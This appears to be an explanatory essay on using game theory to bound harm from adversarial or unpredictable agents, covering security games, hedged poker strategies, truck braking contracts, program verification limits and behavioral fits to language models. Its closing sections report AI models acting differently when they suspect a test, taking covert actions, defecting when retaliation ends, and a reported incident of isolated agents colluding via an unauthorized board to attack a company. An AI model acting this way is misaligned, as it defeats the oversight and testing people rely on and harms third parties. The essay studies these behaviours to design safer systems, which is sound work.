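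In simulated games with randomly generated types, ignoring the possibility of lies made the defender only slightly worse off. When the list of types also included the zero-sum type, it made her much worse off. The best policy then recovered most of the loss, and the randomized policy usually recovered a smaller part. The zero-sum type is often the hardest to rule out, since it describes someone who aims to do as much harm as possible.

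### Distorting λ

An attacker can also hide among others. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, considers a defender who fits a quantal response model with a single λ to all recorded attacks. Most attackers follow that model, but one is perfectly rational and chooses some of his attacks to distort the fit. Butler and colleagues prove that he can move the fitted λ only within a certain interval. The fitted λ is highest when he always attacks the target that is best for attackers, and lowest when he always attacks the worst.

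In the two-gate game, suppose the honest attackers have λ = 0.75 and the guard is at gate A 36% of the time while the defender collects data. About 14% of honest attacks are on gate B. If the deceptive attacker adds one attack on B for every four honest attacks, B's share of attacks rises to 32% and the fitted λ falls to 0.33. The defender then believes that attackers err often and guards B more, leaving A guarded only 26% of the time. A later attack on A is then worth about 3.5 to the deceptive attacker instead of 2.8. He could raise the fitted λ to 0.86 by always attacking A, but the defender would then guard A more.

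To correct for this, the defender finds every true λ that could have produced the fitted one. Even if she knows nothing about the deceiver's aims, a fitted value of 0.33 means the true value is between 0.18 and 0.75. Butler and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the deceiver chose the manipulation that helps him most. They then pick the plan with the best worst case over that range, while also allowing for the deceiver's own later attack.

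In the paper's simulations, this plan gave the defender a much better result than trusting the fitted λ, especially when a large share of attacks was deceptive. But she has to know that share, and in practice she rarely would. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects her to take the data at face value. If he expected the correction, he could choose his attacks to defeat it.

### Secrecy and coin tosses

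Keeping the model secret makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still learn about the model by testing how the system reacts. The programs that beat KataGo found its weakness by playing against it. A self-driving car is even easier to test, since anyone can stand at a curb and see what makes it brake. In Soni and Fox's experiment, some volunteers tested the emergency stop this way. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to audit the model, and a leak can end the protection for a whole fleet at once.

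A randomized patrol schedule keeps its maximin guarantee even if the attacker knows every probability in it. But the guarantee limits only the average loss, which isn't enough when the aim is to make a single disaster very unlikely. If the car slowed to a safe speed on a random half of its passes, the pair at the curb would still cause a collision half the time. To reduce their success rate to 10⁻⁸, the car would have to slow down on practically every pass.

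### A model that may be wrong with probability 1 − p

A hedged strategy takes advantage of the model but limits the loss if the opponent doesn't follow it. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced one such strategy, the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that her opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever is best for him, and she doesn't know which he is doing.

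*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that starts with a random draw only the opponent can see. Standard methods can find an equilibrium of this modified game, and the player's strategy in that equilibrium is her restricted Nash response. When p = 0, she ignores the model and plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, which in a zero-sum game is also maximin. When p = 1, she plays the best response to the model.

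One example is a game of rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1, with a model in which the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| p | Restricted Nash response | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each gesture 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

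The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. Larger games have many more intermediate strategies, which form a nearly smooth curve from complete safety to full exploitation of the model.

Johanson and colleagues prove that every point on this curve is efficient. Let v be the value of the game, the average payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. Suppose a restricted Nash response s can fall short of v by at most ε. This shortfall is its exploitability. Against the partly free opponent, s earns

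p × (its payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

Any other strategy with an exploitability of at most ε earns at least

p × (its own payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

Since s is a best response to this opponent, the first amount can't be smaller than the second. So if p is above zero, s does at least as well against the model as any other equally safe strategy.

The restricted Nash response is not always an attractive hedge. In a zero-sum version of the two-gate game, suppose the model is that 14% of attackers choose B regardless of the guard. The response remains maximin until p reaches 0.87, and above that it leaves B completely unguarded. This raises the defender's average payoff from −1.25 to −0.26 if the model is right, but lowers her worst case to −8.

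Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They usually built the model of each opponent from 5 million recorded hands. They compared best responses with hedged ones whose exploitability, in a simplified version of the game, was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and folding every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The averages below cover all eight opponents, including the one each strategy was designed to beat.

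| Designed to beat | Best response, against that program | Best response, average | Hedged, against that program | Hedged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A60 was weak enough that a near-equilibrium strategy beat it by 93 millibets per hand, yet every best response designed for a different program lost to it. None of these opponents was trying to exploit the best responses. The hedged strategies did much better overall than the best responses, but two of the four in the table still averaged less than the near-equilibrium strategy, which averaged 56 millibets per hand without using a model of any opponent.

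Hedging sometimes helped against other opponents too. The hedged strategy designed for S1239 beat the closely related S1399 by 106, compared with 68 for the near-equilibrium strategy. A program that switched among four hedged strategies during play also did better than the near-equilibrium strategy against two programs it had no model of.

A single value of p is also too crude when the model is based on plenty of data for some situations and almost none for others. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* therefore sets p separately for each decision.

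Traffic is also not zero-sum, which complicates the analysis. A free opponent who does what is best for himself may act very differently from the worst case for the car, so the proof above no longer bounds the car's loss. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, treat confidence in the prediction and the acceptable loss as two separate settings.

### Gambling only with winnings

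In a repeated game, a player can risk what her opponent has already lost through mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* how to do this in zero-sum games while still guaranteeing the value of the game on average. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

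The method depends on gifts, which are choices that give up value against an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has none, because the equilibrium strategy is to play each gesture a third of the time, and every choice breaks even against it. So there is no safe way to exploit even a player who always plays rock.

Suppose the opponent also has a fourth gesture that loses to everything. If he plays it once, he gives away 1, which raises the player's tally of gifts from 0 to 1. She can then risk playing paper for certain in the next round, because she can lose at most 1. If he plays scissors, the tally falls back to 0 and she returns to equilibrium play. If he plays rock, it rises to 2.

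When the player can't see everything her opponent did, she has to compute the tally by assuming the least generous behavior that fits what she saw. The original algorithms also need an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts from, so a starting strategy with a lower worst-case payoff gives a weaker guarantee.

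This suits poker, and perhaps fare inspection, where gains in one round can make up for losses in another, but it doesn't suit a car, because earlier safe encounters with pedestrians who waited don't make up for hitting one.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, make safety independent of the opponent model. Their program counts an opponent's actions and waits until the data show a clear departure from equilibrium. It then builds a cautious model and computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against that exact strategy, and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a fixed budget. A bad model can make the program miss opportunities to exploit an opponent, but its expected loss per hand stays within the budget (apart from a small numerical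 error) even if the opponent knows the strategy.

The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. In one, an opponent first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to the best possible counterattack. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget. A simpler hedge, which played the best response to the model half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise, earned about as much from weak opponents, but its worst-case loss reached 2.04.

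This safety reduced the program's winnings, which settled at an average of 0.21 chips per hand over 800 hands, when 1.17 was possible. The program was especially slow to detect small weaknesses spread over many decisions. Confirming that the frequency of one action has risen from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations of the relevant situation, but 800 hands provide only tens. Of 12 opponents with such weaknesses, the program exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

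*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to exploration, so the program can't risk more than the budget even on a hand it plays only to learn about its opponent.

Li and Huang's check takes a few thousandths of a second because Leduc hold'em is small enough for a computer to examine completely. A street is too large for that, but an engineer could run a similar check on one maneuver. Suppose a pedestrian can step out no closer than 5 m ahead of a car, which immediately brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car hits the pedestrian at 9.4 m/s if it was traveling at 13 m/s, but at only 1 m/s if it was traveling at 9 m/s. The engineer could use a behavioral model to choose the speed and a worst-case calculation to rule out any speed that allows a severe impact. This limits how badly the car can hurt the two people who agreed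 to step out together, although the probability that it hits one of them is still 1.

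## How should other AI systems be modeled?

The other driver in a safety proof may also be a program, which engineers can study and control in ways they can't with a person. They can sometimes read its code or prove facts about it, and can force it to act through an interface, such as a fixed list of messages or a limiter on the brakes. They can also run many copies at once. A thousand copies in a simulator could produce in about eight hours the 347 days of clean driving needed to support a bound of one in a million per ten-second stretch.

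However, a company can replace every copy of a program overnight, and the test results may not apply to the new version. A program may also search for actions that would rarely occur by chance. Suppose a delivery robot has a million possible sequences of moves, and one gets it to its destination soonest by forcing a car to brake. A robot that moved at random would choose that sequence once in a million tries on average, but a planner that simulates every sequence and picks the fastest would choose it every time.

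### A contract between two trucks

Assume-guarantee reasoning verifies each agent separately. Each agent has a contract consisting of an assumption about what the other agents do and a guarantee about what the agent itself does as long as the assumption holds.

Suppose two automated trucks drive one behind the other at 20 m/s. The front truck can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear truck has a heavy load and can brake at only 5 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after the front truck. Their stopping distances are

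front: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

rear: 0.2 × 20 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 44 m,

so the rear truck has to stay more than 19 m behind. If the front truck's contract guarantees that it never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it takes 40 m to stop, and a gap of just over 4 m is enough.

The rear truck's proof assumes that the front truck obeys the braking limit, which the front truck's proof establishes. Two companies can therefore do the two proofs without showing each other their code. But the limit makes the front truck more dangerous to anyone ahead of it, such as a child in the road, because the truck now needs 40 m to stop instead of 25 m.

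### When each guarantee depends on the other

The front truck's guarantee doesn't depend on what the rear truck does. If the trucks instead drive side by side, each may leave its lane to avoid the other, so each can guarantee that it will stay in its lane only by assuming that the other will too. This looks circular, and whether the proof works depends on timing.

Suppose each truck's guarantee for a given tenth of a second depends only on what the other truck did earlier. Both trucks start in their lanes. If either ever left its lane, there would be a first moment when this happened. Both trucks would have stayed in their lanes until then, so both guarantees would still apply and neither truck could leave. Therefore, neither truck ever leaves its lane.

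The argument fails if each guarantee depends on what the other truck does at the same moment. If both trucks swerve at once, both assumptions are false, so neither truck has broken its contract, but they may still collide. Two trucks with the same software could well swerve at once if the same shadow on the road triggers an error in both.

Guarantees that something will eventually happen can also fail when each agent's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each has a contract to go through eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, both have kept their contracts. An engineer can break the deadlock by requiring one of them to go within five seconds whatever the other does.

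### Monitoring the contract

A run-time monitor checks whether an agent is keeping its contract. But a monitor in the rear truck can't prevent a crash if the gap is 4 m and the front truck brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the rear truck starts braking after 0.2 seconds as planned, it hits the front truck about 1.4 seconds after the front truck began braking, at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. To be safe against this violation, the rear truck would need the 19 m gap, which is safe without the contract.

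A limiter between the front truck's driving software and its brakes works better, because it can cap every braking command at 5 m/s². The proof then depends on a small device instead of the whole driving program. The monitor in the rear truck is still useful for problems that give some warning. If the front truck reports that its limiter has failed, the rear truck can drop back to 19 m. At a relative speed of 2 m/s this takes about 7.5 seconds, and the rear truck isn't fully protected until then.

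### What undecidability rules out

Instead of relying on a limiter, an engineer could try to verify the other agent's whole program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the limits of this approach. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule forbids programs from ever opening a certain safe.

Some programs open the safe only if they solve a puzzle. One might search the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could tell whether any given computation runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because the gatekeeper can run them until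 they open the safe.

With a time limit, the question becomes decidable because the gatekeeper can run each program for the full time allowed. But Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finishes early gets this program wrong.

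Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, or accept only programs that come with a proof. The verifier for small extensions to the Linux kernel, for example, rejects any extension it can't prove safe. It therefore rejects some safe ones, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Likewise, the rear truck can stay 19 m behind any truck that has no verified contract.

The hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none. When he wrote programs to defeat each of eight checkers, only the checker that used the full time allowed classified them correctly.

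The main obstacle to verifying large neural networks is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, so a computer could in principle check every input, but even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

### Fitting λ to language models

An engineer who can't verify another agent might fit a behavioral model to it, as researchers do with people. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this with language models, the programs behind chatbots and many software agents. The models played a bluffing game in which each player received a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed to have that number or a higher one, and decided which claims by the opponent to challenge. These are the fitted values of λ:

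| Model | λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.58 |

The intervals are narrow, but the values don't carry over to other games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short term by betraying the other, the fitted λ for the same five models was 0, with upper limits below 0.002. This is probably because they usually cooperated, although betrayal had the higher utility under the formula. Even in the bluffing game, assuming a fixed probability of bluffing predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. The λ estimates also used utilities from an earlier description of the game, with different payoffs from those the models faced.

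The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. When it had a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time if the instructions described the game as a story, and 65% to 67% of the time if they gave only the rules or only the payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with all three versions. Only the story version used the word "bluff", which may explain part of the difference.

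The first version of the study also gave a λ for Kimi K2, which had returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 cases because it reached its output limit. The software recorded the same default move for each empty answer, so the fitted λ described that default. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error in the raw transcripts and withdrew the result.

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted a mixture of reasoning levels and quantal responses to 22 language models in 13 games. The models that did best in most games didn't do best in all of them. GPT-4o's estimated reasoning was also stronger when the prompt gave it a female identity rather than a male one. A fitted parameter therefore describes a model in a particular game with a particular prompt.

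### Reasoning levels that follow the instructions

Level-k models have the same problem. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that standard language models reasoned less deeply than people, while models trained to reason step by step often reasoned more deeply. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models from the older Qwen 2.5 family kept to one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. People in the same game gradually contributed less to a shared fund, but the models' contributions stayed constant or rose.

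*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four newer models in four games designed so that each level of reasoning leads to a different action. When the researchers described how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the models chose exactly the right reply in 71% to 93% of trials, averaged over target levels up to 10. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often stopped one level short.

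When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 recorded moves, their accuracy was 81% to 91% in one game and below 3% in another, even though the moves contained little noise. Such a model's level depends on what the model knows about its opponent, so an engineer can't measure the level once and reuse the result.

### New versions and last rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in 38 games. The models were similar in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. These are the rates for successive versions from two companies:

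| Google | Cooperation | OpenAI | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |

A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would therefore get an agent that cooperated one eighth as often. The decline was limited to OpenAI's smaller models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that λ rose and fell between versions, but those estimates came from the study's earlier, faulty analysis.

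Behavior can also change abruptly within a game. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth. In the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, it never cooperated. A behavioral model fitted to the first nine rounds would have predicted the tenth badly. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round.

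### Behavior in tests and in use

A language model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. By their measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to reduce covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common, so the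 rates in ordinary use may be higher than those measured.

Anthropic reported the same month that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behavior test. This counts only suspicions the model put into words. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned being tested so often in preliminary tests that Apollo expected to learn little about its real tendencies without much more work.

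Suppose a program does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real uses, but detects nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see, on average, one failure in 10,000 tests. If the program detects every test, they will see none, however many they run. The 3/n rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Even if the program can't detect tests, a change of wording like the one that affected GPT-4o-mini's bluffing could make the tests unrepresentative. The limiter on the truck's brakes avoids this problem because it works the same way whatever the driving program detects.

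### Ten copies of one program

People waiting at a curb don't all make the same mistake at once, because they differ in eyesight, mood and hurry, but copies of a program may. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six recent language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they choose differently. A player whose choices are predictable can lose badly.

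When both options offered equal prizes, Gemma 4 (with step-by-step reasoning on) chose whichever the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each one exactly half the time, as game theory recommends. But ten copies given the same prompt would almost certainly agree every time. An engineer who saw only the average might model them as ten independent coin tosses, which all agree only once in 512 times.

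Using models from different companies may not prevent them from all deviating from equilibrium in the same way. Foster tested six models from five companies in a game where one player wins a prize by matching the other's choice. Raising the prize for matching on one option did not change that player's equilibrium strategy, which was to choose each option half the time. But at the highest prize, all six models chose the option with the larger prize at least 95% of the time, as people had in an earlier experiment.

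Telling the models to randomize didn't work either. When the prompt asked for two options with unequal probabilities, such as 2/3 and 1/3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the likelier one after reasoning. With a random number generator, all six models came close to the requested probabilities. But in matching pennies they could decide whether to use the generator, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could still gain 4% to 14% against four of the six. Ordinary code that draws the random number and carries out the choice would be more reliable.

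A single adversary who controls all ten pedestrians is a reasonable model of ten copies of the same AI system, though an unrealistic one of a human crowd. Suppose ten delivery robots running the same software wait at the curb, and each rolls into the road by mistake once in 1,000 passes. If they all make the mistake on the same passes, the car hits at least one of them once in 1,000 passes, compared with once in 22,000 if their mistakes are independent. A failure of all ten therefore has to count as one deviation in an uncertainty budget.

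### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Agents can also lose their independence by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's summary of that report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

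If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have taken part, and the chance of 700 doing so would have been practically zero. The counts don't show how much of the joint behavior came from the messages and how much from similar training. Either could invalidate a proof that multiplies the agents' individual failure probabilities. A proof that relies on isolation therefore needs evidence that the agents can't exchange messages and don't share the same faults. Without evidence of both, the proof should allow for one adversary controlling all the agents.
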